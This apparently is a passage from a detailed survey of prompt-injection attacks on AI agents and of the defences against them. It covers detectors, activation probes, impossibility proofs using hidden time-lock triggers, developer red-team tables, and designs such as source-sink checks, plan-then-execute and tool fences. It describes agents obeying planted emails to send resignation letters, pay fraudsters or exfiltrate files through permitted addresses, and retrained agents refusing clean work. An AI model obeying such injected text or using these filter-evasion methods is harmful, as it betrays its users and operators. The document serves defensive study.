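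PIGuard blocked no clean work overall in this test, but in the study by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only about half as many tasks with PIGuard running as without it. When PIGuard raised a flag, one test may have removed the tool output and the other may have stopped the agent.

Retraining adds little or no delay, but it requires a set of realistic tasks with automatic checks, a program to attack them, and access to the model's parameters. An operator who rents a closed model must rely on its developer to do it. Retraining can also make the agent overly cautious. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of clean tasks before retraining, but only 26–30% after reinforcement learning on the RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks and 15–16% after imitation. PIPETTE avoided this loss by also scoring individual words of the agent's output, which shows where a failed run went wrong. He et al. ran only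 one round of attack and retraining, so they don't know what new weaknesses a second round would find.

Detectors also need labelled data. Competitions supply many examples of attacks. LLMail-Inject, for example, produced about 29,000 distinct emails that demonstrably made an assistant call a tool. Detectors need examples of harmless text that looks suspicious just as much, but a competition to write attacks doesn't produce them.

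### Attackers outside the laboratory

There is much less public evidence about real attackers. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents, but this trade-press report doesn't establish how often the tools work or what they cost to run. Abdelnabi and colleagues point to a flaw that Microsoft disclosed in its Copilot assistant in 2025, which allowed an injection by email. The flaw makes their competition's scenario realistic, but its disclosure isn't evidence that criminals used it.

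In the web survey from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, most of the hosts with injections had put them in HTTP headers, which a server can send to every visitor. These attackers seem to have placed one text in bulk and waited, rather than revising it against a particular agent. If so, many real attacks are more like those in the static tests than those in the competitions, and a detector that handles known attacks would stop a good share of them. But a web survey can't find an injection emailed to one company's accounts department, and that kind of attack would be worth hundreds of attempts.

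## Is reliable detection possible in principle?

Attackers have beaten many detectors, but only a proof could rule out a better one. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

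### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. It is quick to make, but solving it takes about *t* steps that have to follow one another, so sharing the work among many computers doesn't help. In the best-known version, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the maker multiplies two secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is

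*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

The solver squares *r*, divides by *n*, keeps the remainder, and repeats this until they have squared *t* times. The maker knows *p* and *q*, so they can take a shortcut and replace the enormous exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* = 77. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 directly. In a real puzzle, *n* has hundreds of digits and *t* might be in the billions, but the maker still needs only a few thousand multiplications.

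Nobody has proved that the solver has no shortcut, though decades of work in cryptography suggest there is none. A large quantum computer could break this version by finding *p* and *q*. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) points out that most such puzzles fix the number of steps rather than the time, so faster hardware opens them sooner. The theorem likewise compares amounts of computation, not elapsed time.

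### How the proof works

Ball and colleagues start with a program that writes innocent prompts, choosing each word partly at random. The filter has to let these prompts through. Its developer may query the model while training the filter, but the filter can't read the model's parameters.

The attacker's program writes prompts in the same way, except that its "random" numbers come from a prepared string. The string contains a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request that is encrypted with the puzzle's solution as the key. Ball and colleagues disguise the puzzle so that the whole string looks random to anyone who hasn't had time to solve it. The resulting prompt therefore reads like an innocent one, such as a request for a poem.

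The model in the proof recovers the random numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If it finds no hidden request, it answers the visible prompt. A filter that could separate the two kinds of prompt could also separate the prepared string from truly random numbers without spending the time to solve the puzzle. That would contradict the assumption about time-lock puzzles, so no such filter exists.

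### What the theorem leaves open

The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the theorem, which shows only that some models have this weakness. The proof uses a purpose-built model, which in the full version even has a list of harmful prompts to compare with whatever it decrypts.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) replied to this objection in the conference version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. They argue that a body imposing a filter from outside, without seeing inside the models, needs one that works on every model, so a single counterexample is enough to rule that out. This is a good reply for a regulator but a weaker one for an operator, who has chosen one model and needs a filter only for that. The 2025 version also recalls a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts that seemed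 purely theoretical until thieves used it to take over $60 million in 2016. That is a reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it isn't evidence about today's language models.

Ordinary models have a milder form of the weakness. Quanta Magazine describes later work in which researchers hid harmful requests in a simple code that commercial chatbots could read but their filters couldn't. As Chang and colleagues point out, a detector may still reject text that looks strange. That wouldn't stop the prompts in the theorem, which don't look strange.

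The theorem is also about harmful prompts rather than injections, but it allows any definition of "harmful" and "innocent", so the innocent texts could be newsletters and the hidden request could be an order to an agent. Ball and colleagues don't work through this case. This injection would require an agent that searches the garden centre's newsletter for puzzles hidden in its wording, and no operator would knowingly deploy such an agent.

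"Much faster" has a technical meaning that makes the theorem hard to apply to real products. If the puzzle takes *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than *t*^ε steps, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. If *t* is a trillion, the limit is about 63 billion steps when ε is 0.9, a sixteenth of the model's work, but only a million when ε is 0.5. Ball and colleagues note that the largest Llama Guard filter has about 12 billion parameters and that models like GPT-5 are far larger. That gap makes the theorem relevant but doesn't establish that it covers this filter.

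The main theorem also doesn't cover a filter as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues think such a filter would defeat its own purpose, because an operator could use a trustworthy one in place of the untrusted model, and someone would have to make an untrustworthy one safe first. This argument makes sense when the operator distrusts the model. With injection, the operator usually trusts the model but not the email it reads, so running the same model twice, once as judge and once as agent, is expensive but not pointless. An injection could still work on the judge, as Willison objected.

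Ball and colleagues also prove that even filters with more computing power than the model fail if the attacker and the model share a secret key, assuming standard encryption is secure. To plant the key, someone would have to tamper with the model before the operator received it.

Some defences rewrite the input instead of blocking it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that no such defence can at once be continuous, preserve the system's usefulness and make every output safe. A defence is continuous if a small change in the input causes only a small change in the rewritten version. Roughly, a continuous defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged must also leave the borderline prompts right next to them unchanged. The result doesn't rule out defending a system by retraining the model, changing its architecture or accepting some loss of usefulness. A detector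 that replaces flagged text with a notice isn't continuous, but Bhatt and colleagues prove similar results that don't require continuity.

### Instructions and data in one representation

A different argument concerns whether a model can keep instructions and data apart. In a June 2026 preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, independent researchers Pant, Lohani and Kumar claim that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in the usual kind of language model.

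The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, so the word "write" gets the same embedding in an operator's system prompt as in a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues found that between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary users' messages, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. Later layers add context, which can make the model's representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. The argument assumes that these representations never become completely separate.

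Suppose a detector has to guess from the model's representation of a text whether the text is trusted, and both answers are equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

(1 − TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For example, suppose 95% of trusted texts and 5% of untrusted texts produce a pattern in the model, and nothing else distinguishes them. Then TV is 0.9, and the best rule is to guess "trusted" when the pattern appears and "untrusted" otherwise, which is wrong 5% of the time.

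The formula is standard statistics. In practice, the result depends on how close TV is to 1, since a TV of 0.9999 would allow an error rate of 0.005%. Pant and colleagues measured a different distance, maximum mean discrepancy, in Llama 3.1 8B, and got 0.61 at the embeddings, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer. They take this as evidence of substantial overlap, but two distributions that never overlap can also have a low maximum mean discrepancy. These figures therefore don't establish the central assumption, although it is plausible.

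The rest of the argument is about wording. There are endless ways to write the same instruction, and training can cover only some of them, so good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the others. But the model may still handle the others correctly, so the paper is wrong to treat the lack of a guarantee as proof of failure.

Pant and colleagues say nobody can guarantee that a model's decisions about refusing or using tools will stay the same when a text's encoding changes but its meaning does not. This property is also not quite the same as resistance to injection, since an agent that obeyed the instructions in every newsletter, however they were encoded, would have it. When the researchers tested five attack techniques on two small models, neither model followed the injected instructions, though the wording and length of their answers changed.

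The argument is not meant to cover some systems, including models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models that permanently label each token with its source, and systems in which other software decides which tools the agent may use. It also matters less for a detector that screens only tool outputs, because their source is already known.

The formula is more informative when applied to the timber supplier's email, where a detector that reads only the text would have to separate honest changes of bank details from fraudulent ones. If fraudsters write exactly as suppliers do, TV is 0 and the best possible error rate is 50%. More computing power wouldn't help, because the text contains nothing that distinguishes the two. The prompts in Ball and colleagues' main theorem do contain the answer, and a filter given enough time could find it by solving the puzzle.

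### Reading the model's internal states

Ball and colleagues' main theorem covers filters that see only the prompt. It doesn't apply to a detector that reads the model's activations, because that detector can use the results of the model's computation. If the model has solved a puzzle and found a hidden instruction, the instruction is somewhere in its activations, though the detector still has to recognise it.

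*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) is more pessimistic. It considers misaligned models that misbehave when their input contains a secret trigger. It argues that probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations, have the same limits as detectors that read the input, because a computer can efficiently calculate the activations from the input. But this argument holds only if the calculation doesn't need the secret. If the model's parameters contain the secret, its activations may reveal information that the text alone doesn't.

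Attention Tracker, one of the simplest detectors of this kind, measures how far an injection draws the model's attention away from the user's task. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) noticed that only some attention heads show this shift. To find these heads, they use 30 random sentences, with and without a basic override attack, and measure each head's attention to the user's instruction. They keep a head only if its average on clean text minus four standard deviations is higher than its average under attack plus four standard deviations. For example, a head might average 0.60 on clean text with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 under attack with a standard deviation of 0.04. They would keep it because the adjusted clean value, 0.48, is higher than the adjusted attack value, 0.36.

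For each new input, the detector averages these heads' attention to the user's instruction at the last token of the prompt, and flags the input if the average is below a threshold. It needs no training on real attacks and no extra model call. On two datasets and five models with up to 9 billion parameters, Hung and colleagues report AUCs up to 10.0% higher than those of existing detectors. Neither dataset involved agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) addresses agents and proposes replacing the single threshold with a small trained classifier.

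*PIShield* (2025) trains a classifier on the activations at the prompt's final token, in the layer that best separates injected from clean prompts. Its developers acknowledge that it may flag data containing legitimate instructions.

### Recognising an injection or following it

A model can recognise an injection without obeying it, or obey it without recognising it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compared five internal signals on attacks that had worked and attacks that had failed. Besides Attention Tracker and PIShield, it tested:

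- an exposure probe, trained to tell whether an agent's latest tool output contained an injection
- a role-confusion score, which measures how far the model represents untrusted text as if it were a system message
- J-lens, which translates activations into words the model might be about to use, such as "fake" or "fraud".

The researchers used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 clean inputs in the same format. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's response substantially did what the attacker wanted, which happened 800 times with Qwen3.6-35B and 569 times with Gemma-4-26B. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

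| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

PIShield and J-lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones on both models, so they seem to track the presence of an injection. A blatant injection may be easy for the model to both recognise and refuse. Attention Tracker and the role-confusion score detected successful attacks better, so they seem closer to tracking compliance. The exposure probe doesn't fit this pattern, because its developers trained it to detect presence but it also detected successful attacks better.

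The paper cites two other studies that support the distinction. In BASIS, a probe separated injected from clean inputs perfectly but had an AUC of only 0.707 for predicting which injections would succeed. A probe trained to predict success averaged 0.953. The second study covers 634 steps in which an exposure probe had correctly flagged an injection to a small Qwen model. In 47% of them, the model stated the risk and then failed to act defensively.

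The Gemma results need some caution because the researchers replaced 234 failed attacks with successful variants that all had an added line presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. These variants make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector might partly be responding to that line. However, Attention Tracker shows almost the same gap on Qwen, where the figure is only 7%. The study covers two models and one prompt format, and nobody tried to evade the detectors. A high AUC can also hide poor detection at a 1% false-positive rate, as the PromptShield tests showed.

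Which signal is more useful depends on what the operator does with a flag. A compliance signal interrupts fewer tasks, because it need not fire on injections that the model would have refused. A presence signal also reveals failed attempts, which an operator needs to see to shut out a persistent attacker. Neither signal shows whether the user authorised the instruction. If the building firm's owner tells the agent to follow the instructions in the supplier's email, the agent's attention will probably shift to the email whether it is honest or malicious.

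### From proofs to detection rates

No detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than the total variation distance between the injected and clean inputs it reads. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. If those rates are accurate, the distance for those attacks is at least 0.81, so the attacks are quite easy to tell from clean text.

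An attacker who adapts will write texts that look more like clean ones, which lowers the TV. Pant and colleagues expect it to keep falling as the attacker's budget grows, but say they haven't proved this. The attacker can't lower it freely, because the text still has to make the model act. Only experiments can measure how far the attacker can lower it. No theorem predicts how many emails the LLMail-Inject teams would need to beat the LLM judge, or how many more a stronger model would require.

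The proofs are more useful for judging vendors' promises. Ball and colleagues' theorem gives an operator good reason to disbelieve a vendor who guarantees that a small filter will protect any model. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches 99.9% of the attacks on one particular model, but nobody has proved that such a detector exists. An operator who must be certain that an agent can't pay a new account has to restrict payments directly. Some designs for such restrictions come with proofs, unlike detectors.

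## Have better-trained models and limits on agents' actions changed the balance?

Models released in 2026 follow far fewer injections than those released in 2025. Developers have also added safeguards that, in their own tests, stop most of the injections that the models would still follow. An attacker may now have to get past a detector, a model trained to refuse injected instructions, and a program that checks the resulting action. Some newer designs restrict what an agent can do after it reads text from an untrusted source, rather than trying to recognise injections.

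### Trained resistance and added safeguards

Anthropic trains its models with reinforcement learning on simulated web pages that contain injections. The model earns a reward for identifying an injection and refusing to comply, even when it sounds official or urgent.

OpenAI uses a model to find prompt injections that work on its agent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator returns a full record of the target agent's likely reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again, and OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that work. In one of these attacks, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, and the agent did so when the user asked for an out-of-office reply. After OpenAI updated the agent, it noticed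 the instruction and asked the user what to do.

A model trained this way does some of what a detector does, and it also receives the user's request, which most classifiers don't. Developers still add separate classifiers. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attack program that combined known injection techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. For each model, the table shows the share of encountered attacks that succeeded.

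| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards barely reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5, while the improved ones cut the rate by at least 80% for every model. Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards was considerably harder to attack than Opus 4.5 with the original ones, so in this test the safeguards mattered more than the choice of model.

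The safeguards scan all untrusted content before the model reads it, including images and page elements, and change how Claude behaves when they flag a suspected attack. Anthropic improved both the classifiers and the response to a flag, so the test can't show which improvement helped more. It also can't show how well the safeguards would work against new techniques, because the attack program used ones already known to work. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk, and that human experts are consistently better than its automated systems at finding new kinds of attack.

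### The same model on different surfaces

A model can resist almost every attack in one kind of work and fail often in another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never followed an injection in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts and without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

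These percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in Anthropic's later tests. If Anthropic used the same number for Opus 4.6, the safeguards protected only three more scenarios. Gray Swan's stronger attacker also reached 78.6% against Opus 4.5, but it succeeded more often on the first attempt. Opus 4.6 seems to have slowed the attacker without reducing the number of scenarios in which it eventually succeeded.

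The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, covers three surfaces:

- In coding, Gray Swan's Shade attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.
- In computer use, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios.
- In browsing, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, with 10 attempts in each of 129 environments.

The table gives success rates per attempt, with extended reasoning turned on. "Probes" are classifiers that inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them. "Auto mode" combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

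| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probes | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 3.70% | 0% |

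Opus 5 is much harder to attack than Opus 4.8 on every surface, but Sonnet 5 does better than Opus 5 in coding and browsing. Results on one surface can be a poor guide to results on another. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 followed fewer than 1% of attacks in coding and computer use, but almost 30% in the browser. Newer models aren't always harder to attack, either. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives 5.9% for Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, in a browser test that also had 129 environments.

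The probes stopped about 70% of the coding attacks that would have worked on Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but almost none of those that worked on Mythos 5. In computer use, they stopped between 28% and 54%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but an injection in a screenshot may be harder to classify than one in a text file.

Auto mode did far better. The browser attacks worked on Opus 4.8 in about 400 of 1,290 attempts without safeguards, and in one with auto mode. For Mythos 5, the number fell from about 380 to zero. These results are better evidence for auto mode than the zero for Opus 5, because only about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards.

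Those 48 were also concentrated in 11 of the 129 environments, where about 43% of attempts worked. As in Anthropic's earlier browser test, the average success rate was low even though attacks often succeeded in a few situations.

### How adaptive were the attackers?

Anthropic describes these tests as adaptive. In the computer-use tests, Gray Swan optimised the attacker directly on the test scenarios, but in the coding tests it optimised the attacker on earlier models and then used it against the new ones. The coding figures therefore measure how well attacks transfer to Opus 5, and an attacker optimised on Opus 5 itself would probably do better.

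The card doesn't say whether the red-teamers could adapt their browser attacks to auto mode. If they wrote the attacks against a model without auto mode, the zeros show only that auto mode stops attacks that weren't designed to get past it.

Other features of the tests favour the attacker. Shade gets 200 attempts at a scenario it has trained on, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the deployment and risks being noticed. Anthropic also planned a bug bounty to reward outsiders for attacking Opus 5, but was still setting it up when it published the card.

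Anthropic argues that auto mode's two parts are hard to beat together because one checks what comes in and the other checks what goes out. An attack has to pass both, but the benefit depends on how often they miss the same attacks. If each part misses 5% of attacks, the share that passes both is 0.25% if their errors are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. The timber supplier's email could plausibly pass both, because it looks like an ordinary business message and leads to a payment the owner asked for. The card gives no false-positive rate for auto mode in this test, so auto mode's effect on ordinary browsing is unknown.

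### Comparing developers

Gray Swan's newer benchmark allows some comparison between companies. It uses 28 scenarios in which an attacker uses an injection to try to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as stealing data or making a payment. The attacks come from a public competition, and Anthropic's comparison used 1,130 of them that had worked well against several models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* uses a larger set of 1,810 attacks from the same source, collected over a longer period. The table also includes results from GPT-Red, OpenAI's own attack program. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports these results for the three GPT-5.6 models.

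| Model | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, within 15 attempts | GPT-Red, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – | – |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 0.21% |

A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with 15 attempts, the success rate against Opus 5 was below 3.1%. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would have favoured Anthropic's competitors, so they can't explain Anthropic's lead.

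Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often on the larger set, which was used for Astra. This suggests that the attacks in that set are harder to resist, though the versions of Sol or their safeguards may also have differed. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. As a rough guide, Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the smaller set, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's on the larger one.

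The three GPT-5.6 models rank in opposite orders in the two tests. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded least often against Luna, while Gray Swan's succeeded most often against it. A developer that tested only with its own attack program would have picked the wrong model as the most resistant to outside attackers. Detectors also ranked very differently from one benchmark to another.

Results from GPT-Red may also overstate Astra's resistance, because OpenAI used it to train the model as well as to test it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol, which is an 18-fold fall in successful attacks. On Gray Swan's attacks, which people outside OpenAI wrote, the success rate fell only about threefold. This is still a large improvement, and the better estimate of how much the training helped against unfamiliar attackers.

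OpenAI also tested an unusual injection in which an agent doing a browsing task finds a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, GPT-6 Sol in 11%, and Astra, a more expensive model from the same generation as GPT-6 Sol, in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% isn't a typical rate, but the difference between the two GPT-6 models matters to anyone who chooses the cheaper one.

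None of these comparisons is fully independent. Gray Swan built the benchmark with Anthropic's help, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* has outside co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The attacks came from outside competitors, which is reassuring, but they were not adapted to the new models, so the success rates are best read as lower bounds on what an attacker who adapts could achieve. There is less to compare for Google, whose model card for Gemini 3 gave only improvements over earlier models, according to VentureBeat.

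### What zero successes can rule out

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which is the basis for its headline. According to the article, this result holds only with auto mode on.

Suppose an attacker would succeed in a share *r* of all scenarios like these. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 129 is

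(1 − *r*)^129

The test gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate *r*, because at that rate the chance of seeing no successes is 5%. A test of this size would still find no successes 27% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and 88% of the time if it were 0.1%. That lower rate would be a great improvement, but many attacks would still succeed against an agent used by millions of people.

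Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would give a bound of about 0.2%, but attempts in the same environment are too closely related to count as independent. The bound also applies only to attackers like those in the test.

OpenAI also recorded no successful attacks in a larger set of tests. In September 2026, it tested "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra that handle email and other recurring work. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attack emails written by GPT-Red, which knew the agent's tools, its task and its rules for asking permission. None of the 16,600 attack emails worked. In another 100 runs, GPT-Red revised a single email using the agent's responses and tool calls, and none of its 2,638 attempts worked.

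If the runs are independent, each result gives an upper bound of about 3% per run. The second test allowed only about 26 attempts per run, while the LLMail-Inject teams that beat the classifier sent an average of 89 emails before their first success.

Human testers mostly failed when they attacked dots with hidden instructions and malicious attachments, but their initial testing found problems with when dots asked for confirmation and how dots disclosed sensitive information. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, but it acknowledges that some known vulnerabilities remain. The attacks typically need a lot of preparation, together with either a very permissive request from the user or advanced techniques across several applications, and they are often hard to reproduce. So people could find attacks that work even though an automated test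 had no successes in thousands of attempts.

In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, though it was optimistic about reducing the risk. The zeros in the browser test don't contradict this, because a result from 129 cases doesn't guarantee that the problem is solved.

The Decoder called the comparison misleading because scams exploit human inattention and trust, while injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. The objection is fair for the tulip line in the garden centre's newsletter, which no human assistant would mistake for an employer's order. It is less convincing for the timber supplier's change of bank details, which could fool a careful bookkeeper. Better training may nearly eliminate the first kind of failure while leaving the second.

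### Checking what leaves the system

If some injections will always look like ordinary messages, an operator can check the agent's actions instead. OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an email it will read. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or following a link. An attack needs both, so a check on the sink can stop an attack even if its source looked harmless.

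Following a link can be dangerous because the address itself can carry information. If an agent opens an address that points to an attacker's server and contains the user's account number, the attacker gets the number, whatever is on the page.

OpenAI's Safe Url is meant to detect when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url covers links opened by OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches by its Deep Research tool, among other actions.

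Safe Url is still a kind of detector, but its job is easier than that of one that reads incoming email, because it can check whether a web address contains an account number without judging whether the sender is honest. The check depends on the system being able to recognise the user's information when it leaves and to see every route out. OpenAI doesn't give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate in its description.

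Safe Url's main gap is the many injections that don't send information to anyone, such as one that makes the agent add tulips to the calendar or give the user a wrong answer. It also interrupts legitimate tasks that send information, and it relies on the user to read the confirmation. Still, asking users about one named piece of information is more reasonable than telling them to watch for anything suspicious. Anthropic gave this kind of broad advice to users of its Cowork agent, and VentureBeat quotes Willison's objection to it.

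Cowork also shows how a limit on an agent's connections can fail. It ran in a sandbox that blocked most outside addresses but allowed Anthropic's own. According to VentureBeat, researchers at the security company PromptArmor planted an instruction in a file, and Claude sent the user's confidential files through the permitted address. The attack worked on both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5. The permission was too broad because an outsider could also collect data through Anthropic's server.

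Simple numerical limits avoid some of these problems. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who will sometimes believe a false story, and whose employer therefore caps the refunds they can give. The building firm could let its agent pay up to £500 a day, and only to accounts it has paid before. These limits would stop the £8,000 transfer without anyone deciding whether the supplier's email was genuine. They would also hold up a genuine payment of that size until the owner approved it.

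A language model can decide more flexibly which actions to allow, but this brings back the difficulty of judging intent. OpenAI's Auto-review uses a second model to approve or reject certain commands. To test it, OpenAI created examples of disallowed actions by editing records of real work, for instance by removing the part of a user's message that gave permission. Auto-review generally did well but was somewhat weaker when the authorisation was ambiguous.

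### Planning before reading

CaMeL, an agent design from 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the component that plans the agent's tool calls. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives it as an example of plan-then-execute agents. In these agents, a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before the agent reads anything from outside. A language model may then read an email to summarise it or extract a number, but it can't add a step to the plan. Separate software, called the monitor, allows or denies each tool call.

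For "summarise my mail", the plan would be to fetch the messages, summarise them and show the result. If the tulip line caused the summarising model to output a request for a calendar entry, software that strictly enforces the plan would block the request because the plan has no such step, even if nothing had identified the line as an injection.

In a stricter version, called the dual-LLM pattern, the planning model never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text and answers questions about it, so an injection can corrupt only the answers. The fraudster may still succeed. If the building firm's plan is to read the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment, the quarantined model would correctly extract the fraudster's account number and the agent would pay it.

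To prevent this, a CaMeL-style system attaches tags to values and checks them before a tool call. FIDES, another system that Dongol describes, labels content by trust and confidentiality. A policy could stop an agent from using an account number taken from an email for a payment unless the owner approves. The protection depends on the right policy and on the software labelling every value correctly. A strict policy would interrupt every payment to a new supplier, but loosening it too far would let the fraud through.

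Fixing the plan in advance also rules out some useful work. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, nobody can list the steps until the agent has read it. The same is true of much research and troubleshooting, where each result determines what to try next.

### Withdrawing tools after the first untrusted read

Dongol proves that a simpler restriction, called a fence in the paper, can make some injections harmless regardless of their wording. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call.

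In his example, an agent looks up the user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. It can also fetch web pages. A malicious email contains an instruction to fetch an address that includes the account number. A fence removes the agent's ability to fetch pages as soon as it reads the email, so the attacker doesn't get the account number even if the model tries to obey. The user still gets the summary, which doesn't require fetching pages.

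The proof compares the real agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. Let *s* be the user's private data and *a* the text the attacker sends. Write *L*(*s*, *a*) for what the attacker can observe of the real agent, and *R*(*s*, *a*) for what they can observe of the reference agent. In simplified form, the agent is "relatively secure" if, for any two possible values *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the private data,

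*L*(*s*₁, *a*) ≠ *L*(*s*₂, *a*) for some *a* implies *R*(*s*₁, *a′*) ≠ *R*(*s*₂, *a′*) for some *a′*

Under this definition, an injection must not help the attacker tell apart two values that they couldn't also tell apart by sending text to an agent that ignores injections. This allows for useful agents disclosing some information. If the user has told an agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker can see the calendar by requesting one. An injection that gets the same calendar reveals nothing more, so it doesn't count as a leak, even though the agent obeyed it. It would count as a leak if it also got a password reset code.

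The argument for the fence is that there is no injection to obey before the first untrusted read, and after it the monitor refuses any call an injection would trigger. An attacker who sees only permitted calls sees the same calls the reference agent would make. Dongol checked the full theory with Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, in about 31,600 lines.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

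- Trusted software carries out a plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text, and the model can't skip or change its steps.
- Each injection causes a single tool call.
- The times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance, so they don't depend on private data or on what the monitor has refused.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the permitted calls, but not their exact timing or the refused calls.

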